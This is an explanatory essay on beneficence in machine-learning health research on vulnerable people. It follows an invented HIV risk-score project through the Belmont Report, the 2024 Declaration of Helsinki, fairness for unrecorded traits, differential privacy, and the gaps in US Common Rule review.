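# Beneficence and the weighing of benefits against harms in machine-learning health research on vulnerable people

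## What does beneficence ask of a researcher who builds a health algorithm?

Beneficence is a principle of research ethics that obliges anyone who does research on people to do no harm, and to maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms. Ethicists developed the principle with experiments in mind, where a researcher does something to a person, such as injecting a vaccine, withholding a drug or asking distressing questions. In machine-learning health research, a team often does none of this and instead uses software to search the medical records of many thousands of people for patterns that precede an outcome, such as an infection or a suicide attempt. The result is a model, a program that estimates how likely that outcome is for someone new. Researchers call the estimate a risk score.

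A score computed from patients' records to estimate their risk of HIV, for example, could prompt doctors to discuss pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), a medicine that HIV-negative people take to prevent infection, with patients who would benefit but might otherwise never be offered it. The scores also create a list of people likely to catch HIV that those people did not ask for. Whether the list helps or hurts them depends on who sees it and how they use it.

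### From Tuskegee to the Belmont Report

The modern American statement of the principle grew out of a scandal. In 1932 the US Public Health Service, working with the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, began to record the course of untreated syphilis. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the study began with 600 Black men, 399 of them with syphilis. Researchers told the men that they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and gave them free medical exams, meals and burial insurance. They did not obtain the men's informed consent. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice and was becoming widely available, but the researchers did not offer it. *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important* (White, 2020) recounts that the study was planned for six months but ran for forty years, because the Service judged the data too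 important to abandon even after a cure existed.

The Tuskegee study ended after a press report in 1972. A government panel called it "ethically unjustified" because its results were "disproportionately meager compared with known risks". Weighing the results against the risks is a slightly odd way to condemn the study, since it leaves open whether better results would have excused it. The *Beneficence* chapter of Bit by Bit, a textbook on digital research, is stricter and uses Tuskegee as an example of risks that make research impermissible whatever the benefits. Both approaches condemn Tuskegee, but they lead to different conclusions when a project really does promise large benefits.

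In 1974 Congress created a National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects and told it to identify the basic ethical principles of research on people. White traces this to both Tuskegee and a 1966 article in which the physician Henry Beecher described a series of ethically dubious studies from the medical literature. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp, who drafted the Commission's statement of principles, remembered Tuskegee in a 2004 oral-history interview as a "big red flag" in the background rather than a case whose details shaped the text (Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), *Tom Beauchamp*). The Commission issued its statement, the Belmont Report, in 1978 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The Common Rule, the US federal regulation on research with human subjects, later built on it.

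The Report gives beneficence two rules: "do not harm", and "maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms". The Commission knew that these rules conflict. It cites the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that it is wrong to injure one person whatever the benefit to others, but concedes that researchers can learn what is harmful only by exposing somebody to risk. So the first rule cannot forbid all risk. The difficulty is deciding when a possible benefit justifies the risk.

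The Belmont Report asks for a systematic and non-arbitrary assessment in making that decision. It warns that "balance" and "favorable ratio" are metaphors and that reviewers will rarely have numbers. Still, a team can check the assumptions behind its study, state the nature, probability and size of each possible harm separately, explain how it reached its estimates, and look for a less risky way to gain the same knowledge. Possible harms include legal, social, psychological and economic harm as well as bodily injury, and they may affect families and society, not only the subject. A reviewer who looked only for bodily injury would find almost nothing to worry about in the early stages of developing an HIV score.

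Belmont's other two principles are respect for persons and justice. Respect for persons requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information, and that those less able to decide for themselves be protected. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who receives its benefits. A patient might freely agree to a dangerous and badly designed study, which would satisfy the demand for consent but still violate beneficence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes the Commission as holding that researchers should not even ask people to consent to more risk than the expected benefits warrant. A study might also do far more good than harm overall but be unjust because poor patients bear the harm while richer ones receive the benefits. The report itself separates the principles less clearly. In the HHS interview,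 Beauchamp called the section on respect for persons a "mishmash" that had absorbed considerations of beneficence and non-maleficence, and said that he had argued for keeping them apart and lost.

### Is the duty not to harm a separate duty?

While he was drafting the Belmont Report, Beauchamp was also writing a textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, with James Childress. *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* lists four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice. Non-maleficence is the duty not to inflict harm, which Belmont includes in beneficence. White quotes Beauchamp and Childress's two reasons for separating them. They argue that merging the two duties obscures a distinction people make in ordinary moral talk, and that ordinary morality treats the duty not to injure as more stringent than the duty to benefit. Weighing benefits against harms remains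 part of beneficence in this scheme. In a law-journal article, Beauchamp defines beneficence as both providing benefits and balancing them against risks and costs.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, non-maleficence consists of prohibitions that a person must follow impartially towards everyone, whereas beneficence demands positive action and often permits choosing whom to help. A researcher can refrain from exposing the records of everyone in a dataset, but she cannot bring PrEP to all of them. The essay *Medical ethics* gives another reason to separate the two duties, which is that we must not harm even people we have no obligation to help. A data scientist who receives a file of 100,000 records has no patients and may not owe treatment to anyone in the file, but she still has a duty not to make their lives worse.

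*Epistemic Injustice and Nonmaleficence* cites one critic who denies that non-maleficence has priority over the other principles and another, the philosopher William Frankena, who treats it as part of beneficence. Bernard Gert, by contrast, held that only the rules against causing harm bind everybody, and that duties to help come with particular roles, such as a doctor's.

If the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to benefit, a benefit to one person does not simply cancel an equal harm to another. Suppose one man loses his job and his home because his HIV score leaks, while the same score spares another man an infection. The project may still be wrong even if its total benefits exceed its total harms. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints*, a chapter from a book on bioethics, makes this point through rights, which it says ordinarily defeat appeals to the general welfare but can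 give way when the gain is large enough. A strong duty not to harm still permits some risk. The chapter rejects a flat rule against imposing risk because nearly everything people do imposes some. It proposes a rule against excessive risk instead, which depends on how likely and how bad the harm is and on whether the circumstances justify taking the chance.

Beauchamp and Childress refuse to rank their principles in advance. They treat each as "prima facie" binding, which Ebbesen and Pedersen (2007), in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, explain as binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation in a particular case. "More stringent" therefore has to mean something like "usually heavier". In practice, a research team needs a stronger case than a modest expected surplus of good over harm when the harm falls on people who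 get none of the good.

### An HIV risk score, stage by stage

How often that happens depends on the project's stage. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2021) divides a project into problem selection, data collection, outcome definition, algorithm development and the period after deployment. The steps between finishing a model and using it on patients need to be divided more finely, because different people are at risk at each one.

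The choice of research problem determines who could benefit, though it exposes nobody's data. HIV looks like a good choice by this standard, since Chen and colleagues report that its share of global health research spending is at least five times smaller than its share of the global disease burden. The team must also choose whether to predict who will become infected, who already has HIV without knowing it, or who will drop out of treatment, and each prediction would serve different people. Suppose the team chooses to predict future infection so that people at risk can be offered PrEP.

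Next the team gathers records and links them, which means matching the entries in hospital, laboratory, pharmacy and public health files that belong to the same person. Linking usually requires names or other identifiers, at least temporarily. A leak could reveal a person's infection, sexual history or drug use, and the people in the files gain nothing yet. People missing from the files avoid that risk, but the model may work badly for them. Chen and colleagues note that undocumented immigrants may stay away from health care for fear of deportation, and that uninsured Black and Hispanic patients in the US are less likely than privately insured white patients to have a primary care provider with electronic records. McKee (2023) argues in *Human Participants in AI Research* that to build systems that treat marginalised groups fairly, developers must collect data from vulnerable members of those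 groups, which puts those individuals' privacy and safety at risk.

Training adjusts the model until its scores fit the outcomes in old records. This adds little risk for the people in the data beyond the continuing chance of a leak, but mistakes made in training can later affect other people's care. Chen and colleagues describe a model for acute kidney injury that used data from 703,782 adult patients, only 6.38% of them female, and performed worse on women. They also cite a study of laboratory tests in which features of the care process predicted three-year survival better than the patients' physiology did. An HIV model could go wrong in a similar way, because someone who never takes an HIV test never appears in the records as a case. The model may therefore partly learn to predict who gets tested.

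The project already differs from a drug trial, in which the person who risks side effects may also get better if the drug works. In the HIV project, the most informative records belong to people who became infected, and PrEP can't help them because it only protects people who are still HIV-negative. They supply their histories and bear the risk that their records will be exposed. The people the model later scores may live in another city and be scored years later. Of these, the only ones who benefit directly are those who would otherwise have caught HIV, whose score is high enough to alert a clinician, and who then accept PrEP and keep taking it. Someone in the training data may also benefit, since an HIV-negative patient may come back and receive a score, but nothing guarantees it.

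The Belmont Report does not rule this arrangement out. It gives special weight to risks and benefits for the immediate subject, but accepts that other people's interests may "on some occasions" justify a risk by themselves, as long as the subject's rights are protected. Its principle of justice adds that publicly funded research should not unduly involve people from groups unlikely to benefit from the results. Research would meet this condition at the level of the group if gay men with HIV supplied data that later protected other gay men, but not if a public hospital's patients supplied the data and only private clinics could afford the product.

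Next, the team runs the model on past records that were kept out of training and compares its scores with what happened. The two most important measures here are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, and positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases. In an invented population of 100,000 HIV-negative patients, 200 become infected with HIV over the next two years. The model flags 2,000 people, including 100 of those 200. Its sensitivity is 50% (100 out of 200), and its positive predictive value is 5% (100 out of 2,000).

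| Invented example | Patients | Future infections | People flagged | Correctly flagged | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population, high cut-off | 100,000 | 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 50% | 5% |
| General population, low cut-off | 100,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 160 | 80% | 2% |
| Sexual health clinic, high cut-off | 10,000 | 200 | 287 | 100 | 50% | 35% |

Lowering the cut-off finds 60 more future infections and flags 5,940 more people who would have stayed negative, or 99 extra false alarms for each extra case. The clinic row uses the same model with the same rate of false alarms among people who stay negative, and its positive predictive value is seven times higher only because infection is more common there. Whether the model is good enough also depends on what happens after a flag. Nineteen needless conversations about PrEP for each useful one may be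 acceptable if they are short and private. But if an employer or a violent partner could learn of the flag, nineteen people would be needlessly exposed to that risk for each person flagged correctly.

A model that passes may then run silently, scoring current patients from their live records without showing clinicians the results, while the team checks whether its predictions are accurate. This creates new labels for identifiable patients, who bear the risk of a leak and, by design, gain nothing. A harder worry arises if the model flags a man in March and he tests positive in October. *Nonmaleficence and Negative Constraints* defines harming someone as making him worse off than he would have been without the intervention, so by that definition the team has not harmed him. According to the chapter, people are responsible for omissions only if they had a duty to prevent the harm. The Stanford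 Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one influential test, under which such a duty exists when someone's basic interest is in serious danger, help is necessary and likely to work, and the burden on the helper is small compared with the benefit.

Early in a silent run, the team can fairly defend not acting on the scores, because their accuracy is unproven and no one on the team knows whether acting on them would work. That defense weakens as evidence comes in. Tuskegee is only a loose parallel, because those men had a confirmed disease and the researchers deceived them, but it shows what can happen when a study has no point at which researchers must stop watching. A team that takes beneficence seriously would set that point before the run begins.

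A trial is the stage most like ordinary medical research. Clinicians at some sites see the scores while other sites carry on as usual, and the team compares how many patients start PrEP and how many become infected. Patients in the first group may benefit directly, but they may also suffer side effects or an unwelcome disclosure, and a low score may falsely reassure a clinician who would otherwise have asked. The people whose data trained the algorithm have no particular claim to a place in either group.

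In routine use the score runs for everybody, so more people can gain or lose from it than at any earlier stage. Chen and colleagues point to models that guided referrals to care-management programmes for millions of patients and left out Black patients whose health was similar to that of white patients. Yet oversight may weaken at this stage. The Belmont Report reserves ethical review for activities with some element of research, and it counts an intervention as practice when its sole purpose is the well-being of the individual patient and it has a reasonable expectation of success. A hospital can plausibly describe its HIV score that way. The model's accuracy also becomes harder to judge, because a man who is flagged, takes PrEP and stays negative looks the same in the records as a false alarm. The model's positive predictive value therefore appears to fall as the programme prevents more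 infections, and a team that retrains the model on those records will train it not to flag the people it was helping.

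## Should vulnerable people be kept out of the data or brought in?

A team planning an HIV score has to decide early whose records to use. Leaving out the people who would suffer most from a leak protects them from it, but the model may then work poorly for them, as the kidney-injury model trained mostly on men performed worse on women. Research ethics long tended to favour excluding vulnerable people. Whether excluding them is right for algorithms depends partly on who counts as vulnerable, which ethicists disagree about.

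### Categories and layers

According to *Chasing ‘vulnerability’ across six decades of the Declaration of Helsinki* (Lindholm, Karjalainen and Launis, 2025), the Belmont Report was the first research guideline to mention vulnerability. Its examples were groups such as racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people living in institutions. US regulation also protects people by group. In eCFR's *Title 45*, the Common Rule is subpart A, and three further subparts add protections for pregnant women, fetuses and newborns, for prisoners, and for children. Saint Louis University's *Subpart B* gives some of the conditions for research on pregnant women. Any risk to the fetus must come solely from procedures that may directly benefit the woman or the fetus. Without such a benefit, the risk to the fetus must be no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, and the study must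 seek important knowledge that researchers cannot get any other way.

These conditions make sense for a drug trial, but a pregnant woman faces a different danger when researchers use old medical records. *Ethical Imperatives for Working With Diverse Populations in Digital Research* (Herington, Connelly and Illes, 2023) points out that people who can become pregnant run special legal risks if someone re-identifies them and learns about their reproductive health. A committee that checked only for risk to the fetus would miss this danger. None of the three subparts covers gay men or people who inject drugs, whose records matter a great deal to an HIV score. The Common Rule does tell researchers to consider anyone vulnerable to coercion or undue influence, but that mainly concerns pressure to take part, and a hospital that assembles a dataset without asking patients has no need to pressure them.

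Research ethics policies still usually identify vulnerable people by listing groups. Grigis, Beretta and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability in research ethics*, reviewed 79 policy documents and found that they tended to name vulnerable groups instead of defining vulnerability, and to tie vulnerability to informed consent. They add that ethics committees prefer lists because lists are simpler to apply. Lists also make it harder for researchers to argue for exceptions, for example by saying that the particular prisoners they want to study seem content.

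One problem with lists of vulnerable groups is that they grow. In 2000 the World Medical Association (WMA) named five such groups in its Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known international statement of ethics for medical research, including people who would not benefit personally from the research. Critics quoted by Lindholm and colleagues objected that the list now covered every conceivable participant, and that "if everyone is vulnerable, no one is entitled to special protection". Carol Levine and her co-authors added that labels stereotype everyone in a group and distract from dangers in the study itself.

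Levine's criticism prompted the bioethicist Florencia Luna to rethink the concept of vulnerability. In *Vulnerability as Layers* (2021), an interview for the podcast Just Emergencies, Luna describes vulnerability as a set of layers that people can gain or lose. She doesn't count being a woman as a layer, but she does count having an unwanted pregnancy in a country that forbids abortion. Her example was Argentina, which passed a new abortion law in December 2020, after she recorded the interview. A change in the law can remove such a layer even if nothing about the women changes.

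Luna (2019), in *Identifying and evaluating layers of vulnerability*, rejects fixed taxonomies and treats layers of vulnerability as dispositions, in the way that glass is fragile but breaks only when something hits it. She calls the trigger a stimulus condition. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, health workers had a layer of vulnerability that inadequate protective equipment could trigger. Some layers also cascade, creating new layers or worsening existing ones. A researcher following Luna identifies the layers and ranks them by how harmful and probable each one is, whether its triggers are nearby, and whether it could cascade. The ranking holds only for the situation at hand. The researcher then has to avoid making the layers worse, remove them where possible and otherwise minimise them. Luna also wants people to gain the power to do this for themselves.

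Suppose two gay men receive the same high HIV risk score. One is open about his sexuality and has a secure job. The other lives with relatives who would throw him out if they knew he was gay. If a relative opened a letter to him about PrEP, it could trigger a cascade in which he loses his home, then his job, and then stops going to the clinic. The research team can't change his family, but it can make sure that no one sends letters. A committee that judged vulnerability by the category "gay men" would treat both men alike and might exclude both.

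The obvious drawback of Luna's approach is that it requires judgement, and two committees may judge differently. *Investigating assumptions of vulnerability*, a case study of the exclusion of psychiatric inpatients from genetic research, accepts this drawback, arguing that relying on a taxonomy encourages box-ticking, so that committees overlook other sources of vulnerability and how they interact. Machine learning makes the approach harder to apply, because nobody can look into the circumstances of 100,000 patients one by one. A team can still work backwards from the triggers of vulnerability, since it creates many of them itself when it decides who holds the file, who sees a flag and how the clinic contacts people. Categories can remain as a minimum underneath that analysis, but they are a poor substitute for it.

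### What the Declaration of Helsinki now requires

In October 2024, the World Medical Association rewrote the two paragraphs on vulnerability in the Declaration of Helsinki. The Declaration covers research on identifiable data as well as on people's bodies, so both paragraphs apply to identifiable medical records.

Paragraph 19 of the World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) attributes greater vulnerability to factors that may be "fixed or contextual and dynamic", which is compatible with both categories and layers. It adds that when vulnerable people have distinctive health needs, excluding them from research can prolong or worsen the disparities they face. Researchers must therefore weigh the harms of exclusion against the harms of inclusion, and give the people they include support and protections suited to their situation.

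The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki 2022-2024 Revisions* (2024) explains that the drafters were responding to commentators who said the 2013 version made exclusion the default and so deepened inequities. Its example is the continuing lack of information about how safe and effective drugs are in children. *Ethical aspects of vulnerability in research* (Weisser-Lohmann, 2012) reports that, depending on children's age and place of treatment, up to 80% of their prescriptions were off-label, meaning outside the uses that regulators had approved. Children kept out of trials were still given untested drugs, but in ordinary care, where doctors had little evidence to go on.

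Paragraph 20 sets stricter conditions for people in situations of "particular vulnerability". The research must respond to their health needs and priorities, and the individual, group or community must stand to benefit from the results. Researchers may include these people only if the work cannot be done with a less vulnerable group, or if leaving them out would prolong or worsen their disparities. The drafters replaced the earlier "non-vulnerable" with "less vulnerable" because almost every participant is vulnerable to some degree.

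An HIV score passes some of these tests easily. A team can't learn to predict infection from people who are hardly ever exposed to HIV, so it needs the records of people at risk. The group stands to benefit only if its members can get PrEP. Their priorities are harder to establish, because they might prefer cheaper PrEP or an evening clinic to a new algorithm, and the team won't know unless it asks them. By contrast, a hospital that wants to predict missed appointments might copy patients' HIV status into the training data simply because it is in the file. That project doesn't respond to any particular need of people with HIV, and other patients' records would probably serve as well, so under paragraph 20 it should leave out patients with HIV.

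The PREPARED project, an international research-ethics project that commented on the draft, objected to its focus on protections for "some" individuals, groups and communities. It thought the word could mislead, since everyone in a situation of vulnerability should benefit from the protections. PREPARED aimed this comment at paragraph 20 and lists it among the changes that the drafters made. The final paragraph 20 does not contain the word, but paragraph 19 still opens with it. The objection matters in practice because a team working with records may identify, say, the prisoners and the pregnant women, then stop looking and miss the man whose relatives would throw him out. But if the WMA dropped the distinction altogether, it would again face the complaint made about its 2000 list, that nobody gets special protection if everybody does. The word does least damage if researchers decide afresh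 for each study whom it covers.

PREPARED also persuaded the drafters to keep the phrase "being wronged" alongside harm, because a study that deceives people can wrong them without harming them. The same can happen in work on records. If a hospital secretly labels a patient as probably gay, he may have a legitimate complaint even if the label never causes him any loss.

Lindholm and colleagues raise the deeper problem that the harms of inclusion fall mainly on the individuals who take part, while the harms of exclusion fall mainly on a group, often much later, when doctors treat its members without good evidence. A patient deciding whether to have an operation weighs risks and benefits to themselves, but here, as in the HIV project, one set of people bears the risk and another gains. The Declaration also holds that the purposes of research can never take precedence over the rights and interests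 of individual participants. Under that rule, a large harm from exclusion is a strong reason to find a safer way of including people, but it does not by itself entitle a team to expose them to harm.

### How a model fails people it has rarely seen

Excluding vulnerable people from the data can harm them because machine-learning models are usually trained to be right on average. If 950 of 1,000 patients belong to one group and 50 to another, a model can be wrong about every one of the 50 and still be right 95% of the time.

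A model's overall results can hide its failure for one group. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for finding patients who might benefit from PrEP. It correctly identified 38.6% of future HIV cases. On records kept out of training, it identified 46.4% of cases among men and none among women. These figures imply that about one in six of the future cases were women, and the model missed all of them. A hospital that saw only the 38.6% might have introduced the model believing it would modestly help everyone.

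We can't tell from the percentages why the model failed. The training data may have included too few infected women for the model to learn from, in which case more women's records would help. Or the records may have held few clues to a woman's risk, which might depend on what her partner does, in which case more of the same records would help very little. Herington and colleagues similarly distinguish bias in who enters a dataset from bias in how researchers measure them. Studies that rely on people who already use an app or a device tend to over-represent the white, wealthy, young and healthy, which better recruitment can correct. But some wearable sensors are less accurate on dark skin, and collecting more readings with the same sensor mostly adds more bad readings. Developers still need dark-skinned volunteers so that they can test and repair the device.

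Including vulnerable people in the data is therefore often necessary but sometimes not enough. In the PrEP case, the developers could at least detect the failure because the records gave each patient's sex. If the records do not show who is transgender, nobody can run the same check for trans women.

### A trait that is dangerous to record

Tomasev and colleagues call sexual orientation and gender identity "unobserved characteristics" and give several reasons why the data are missing. Whoever designed the form may not have thought to ask. Patients who have faced discrimination may not want to tell a doctor. Some governments restrict the collection of this data to protect people. Identities can also change over time and between social settings, so a fixed label may be wrong even when the patient gave it honestly.

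People who publish medical datasets also routinely remove HIV status and substance abuse to protect patients' privacy. The researchers accept that this may be necessary, but they point out that the model loses information that might have improved its predictions. Nobody can then measure how well it works for the patients concerned, so their care may get worse without anyone being able to show it. Trans patients face a further problem. Most of the data behind personalised medicine comes from people who are not trans, so developers may have very few examples of how hormone treatment interacts with other illnesses and drugs.

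The case for leaving the field blank is just as serious, since people who are exposed can lose their jobs or, in some countries, their freedom or their lives. Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by building models that search clinical notes for signs of a patient's sexual orientation or gender identity, with the worthy aim of checking the quality of care. Tomasev and colleagues object that such a model may out patients who have not told their doctors. A blank field also protects patients less if software can fill it in from the rest of the record. In 2017 researchers at Stanford trained a model on 35,326 facial images to guess people's sexual orientation, and reported high accuracy. Critics have since found serious flaws in the work, but better methods would make the privacy problem worse.

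Other methods try to improve fairness without the missing label. One of them, adversarially reweighted learning, gives more weight in training to groups of patients on whom the model does badly. It finds these groups through recorded traits that tend to accompany the missing one, as a postcode may accompany race. This could help some unlabelled patients, but it offers little to those whose records look like everyone else's, and the team still can't confirm that trans women in particular are better off. Asking patients to volunteer the information gives firmer evidence, but only about those who answer, and they may well be the patients with the least to fear from disclosing it.

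Ashwin, Agnew and colleagues (2021), organisers of the advocacy group Queer in AI, treat privacy as the foundational requirement in *Rebuilding Trust*. They want developers to leave gender out unless they need it for a specific purpose that users have agreed to, and then to rely on how people identify themselves. Checking whether an HIV model misses trans women could be such a purpose, but filling in a standard field just because the software has one could not. They also want users to be able to change or delete their data. Herington and colleagues usefully suggest storing demographic details separately from the main data, so that the people who train the model never need to see them and an auditor can join the two files only for the check.

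Separate storage reduces the number of people who can see the label, but it doesn't make the patient stand out any less. Herington and colleagues note that the risk of re-identification is especially high for members of very small minorities and people who belong to several minorities. A county may have only one trans woman in her forties from a particular refugee community. Her age, gender identity and country of birth would be enough to identify her, even with her name removed. She is also the kind of patient a model has learned least about. Both problems arise because patients like her are rare, so it is hard to solve one without making the other worse.

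### Can added noise solve the problem?

Herington and colleagues list differential privacy as a possible solution for research that could stigmatise people. It adds random noise to results so that they reveal almost nothing about whether any particular person's data went into them.

An old survey trick shows how this works. Each patient privately tosses a coin before answering "Are you transgender?" Those who get heads answer truthfully. Those who get tails toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" on file is then only weak evidence that a patient is transgender, because about a quarter of all patients will say "yes" by chance alone. The hospital can still estimate how many patients are transgender. If 27% of 10,000 patients answer "yes", chance accounts for about 25 percentage points. The other 2 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 4% of all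 patients are transgender. The typical error in that estimate is just under one percentage point. With only 100 patients, it would be about nine points, too large for the estimate to be useful.

The general definition compares two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain person's record and the other does not. A procedure is differentially private if, for every possible set of results S,

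P(result in S with her record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without her record),

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the promise. At ε = 0.1, including her record can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, which is weaker protection.

A hospital can publish a count under this rule by adding or subtracting a random number of people, with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1 that average is ten people, whatever the group's size. Suppose a hospital network wants to know whether its HIV model works equally well for two groups. Suppose also that the model predicts exactly half the future cases in each group, and that the network already knows how many cases there were.

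| Invented example | Future cases | Correctly flagged | True sensitivity | Published figure if noise subtracts 10 | Published figure if noise adds 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay and bisexual men | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Trans women | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The published figure is precise for the men, but readers can't tell from it whether the model catches all of the trans women or none of them. Setting ε at 1 would cut the average error to one person and give a usable range of roughly 45% to 55%, but it would weaken privacy. Privacy would weaken further with every additional question about the same people, because the ε values add up. Ten such statistics would bring the total to 10, and the guaranteed limit would then be a factor of about 22,000, which is too loose to give much protection.

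Training a model under differential privacy runs into the same difficulty. If removing one person can change the chance of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, then removing a group of k people, one after another, can change it by at most e^(kε). For ten trans women and a strict ε of 0.1, the limit is e^1, or about 2.7. If training without their records had a 10% chance of producing a model that works for people like them, including their records could raise that chance to 27% at most. For 1,000 men, the limit is e^100, which is too large to restrict anything. The limit follows from the definition of differential privacy, so better engineering can't remove it. A guarantee strict enough to hide each person well also limits what a model can learn from a handful of people, and loosening it to let the model learn more hides each of them less.

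Differential privacy usually protects the published results or the finished model, but the hospital still holds the original records, which someone could steal or a court could demand. The coin-toss method avoids this because the hospital never learns the true answers, but it needs even more participants. Neither version hides findings about the group as a whole, which can harm people who gave no data.

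The technique can ease the conflict considerably for large groups, but small groups need additional measures. If ten hospitals each had 20 future cases among trans women, they could pool them. An average error of ten people out of 200 would then shift the published sensitivity by only five percentage points. However, somebody would have to combine the hospitals' counts without exposing individual patients. Alternatively, a team could ask trans patients to let a trusted auditor see their labels, on terms the patients helped to set. If neither is possible, the team should state plainly that it does not know whether the model works for trans women, and clinicians should not take a low score as a reason to skip the conversation about PrEP.

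## When does an algorithm project get an ethics review at all?

The precautions described so far, such as storing sensitive labels separately or admitting that nobody knows whether a model works for trans women, are voluntary unless someone can require them. In the United States, that would be the job of an institutional review board (IRB), a research ethics committee that must approve research on people before it begins. But much machine-learning research on hospital records doesn't need an IRB's approval, because the Common Rule's definitions and exemptions exclude it from review before anyone has compared its benefits with its harms.

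### One project under the Common Rule

Suppose a university hospital wins a federal grant to build the HIV score from its own patients' records. The grant matters because the Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. A company building the same model with its own money might fall outside the Rule, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has separate rules for testing medical devices on patients.

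The Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Some developers argue that training a model doesn't qualify, since they are only building a tool. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), an expert panel that advised HHS, accepted this argument only for an algorithm that will never be applied beyond its original dataset (*IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research*, 2022). SACHRP compared an algorithm meant for future patients to a new diagnostic test and wanted the same degree of oversight for both, so on its view the HIV score is research.

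The patients must also count as human subjects. A human subject is a living person about whom a researcher obtains information by dealing with them directly, or whose "identifiable private information" the researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Patients who have died don't count, even if a leak would hurt their families. SACHRP thought that the drafters never meant the word "about" to exclude patients whose data a model uses only to find general patterns.

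Whether a project gets a review usually depends on whether the researcher can readily tell whose information it is. If the hospital's data office strips out everything that identifies patients, and gives the team no way to restore it, the patients are not human subjects and the Rule does not apply. Our team can't avoid the Rule this way if it links the files itself, because it needs patients' names to match their laboratory results to their pharmacy records.

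An algorithm project can probably use the exemption in Section 46.104(d)(4) for secondary research, which is research on information collected for another purpose, such as treatment. A project qualifies if it meets any one of four conditions. One is that researchers record the information in a form that doesn't readily reveal identities, and do not contact or re-identify anyone. Another covers researchers whose use of health records already falls under HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy. A hospital team that meets the HIPAA condition can keep patients' names in its files and still be exempt.

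Exempt research doesn't have to show that its benefits justify its risks, because that requirement is one of the criteria for IRB approval in section 46.111, and exempt research doesn't need that approval. Under HIPAA, a team without patients' permission normally still needs a waiver from an IRB or a privacy board. The board asks whether the plan protects privacy and whether the research could practicably go ahead without the waiver. It doesn't have to consider whether the model will miss every woman, or what a violent partner might do with a flag.

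The vulnerability of the people in the file rarely changes this. The exemption covers research using the records of children and pregnant women. It covers research on prisoners only if the study is aimed at a broader population and includes prisoners incidentally. So a team building a score for use in prisons would need approval, but our hospital team would not need it merely because a few of its patients were in prison.

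Suppose the researchers work at a university department outside HIPAA's reach and must keep names so that they can follow people for years. Their project is not exempt, so an IRB must decide whether it poses more than minimal risk, meaning more than the risk of daily life or routine examinations. SACHRP expected most such projects to pass as minimal risk, reasoning that collecting and using data has become a normal part of everyday life. This argument is weak for HIV records because, although shops track their customers every day, very few people face a daily risk that an employer will learn they are likely to catch HIV.

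Minimal-risk research on existing records can qualify for expedited review, in which one experienced reviewer can approve a study without a full committee meeting. HHS's list of eligible research excludes studies where identifying the subjects could expose them to prosecution, stigma or the loss of a job, unless the researchers' protections keep the risk of a breach minimal. The reviewer must therefore look at the team's data security, and a team with good security will probably meet this condition.

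The IRB can also waive consent if the study is minimal risk, couldn't practicably be done without the waiver, and won't harm the subjects' rights and welfare. SACHRP thought a waiver "very likely" for research of this kind. There is a good reason to grant one. In *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (2024), a report on a workshop by HHS's Office for Human Research Protections, the IRB chair Benjamin Silverman says that asking for consent would respect patients' autonomy, but would probably be impracticable for large datasets and would make them less representative, because people who agree to join studies differ from those who don't.

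The table follows the HIV project through these rules.

| What the team does | Likely treatment under the Common Rule | Must an IRB weigh benefits against harms? |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model on records it cannot identify | Not research on human subjects | No |
| Trains it on named records covered by HIPAA | Exempt | No |
| Trains it on named records outside HIPAA, and keeps the names | Expedited review, probably with consent waived | Yes, but mainly the risk of a leak |
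| Runs it silently on current patients | Research on human subjects, but possibly exempt under the HIPAA condition | Possibly not |
| Shows the scores to doctors in a trial | IRB review | Yes, for the people in the trial |
| Uses it in routine care | Usually not research | No |

The silent run is the least settled of these. HHS added the word "generates" to the definition of a human subject in 2018, and a new HIV score attached to a named patient is plainly generated information. But the exemption isn't limited to records that already existed when the study began, so a hospital could argue that it covers the silent run too. Iris Jenkins, who directs research integrity at Virginia Tech, told the OHRP workshop that IRBs probably don't treat borderline AI projects consistently. Her example was researchers who strip identifiers from private data and feed the result into an AI tool.

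### Why social benefits count and social harms mostly do not

When an IRB does review a project, section 46.111(a)(2) governs how it weighs benefits against risks. Under the eCFR text of the Justice Department's parallel rule, the benefits subjects can expect, together with "the importance of the knowledge" the study may produce, must justify the risks they run. That knowledge mostly benefits other people, so benefits to society count in a project's favour.

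Harms to society are treated differently. IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge", such as effects on public policy, among the research risks they are responsible for, according to a rule quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* by Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb.

In the earlier invented example, the model correctly flagged 100 people and wrongly flagged 1,900. An IRB reviewing the training study may count as a benefit the knowledge that could help prevent those 100 infections. If it broadly reads the bar on considering harms from applying that knowledge, it may not count what happens to the other 1,900 when a hospital acts on their flags. The review would still protect the people in the training data, at least on paper, but not the people the model will later label.

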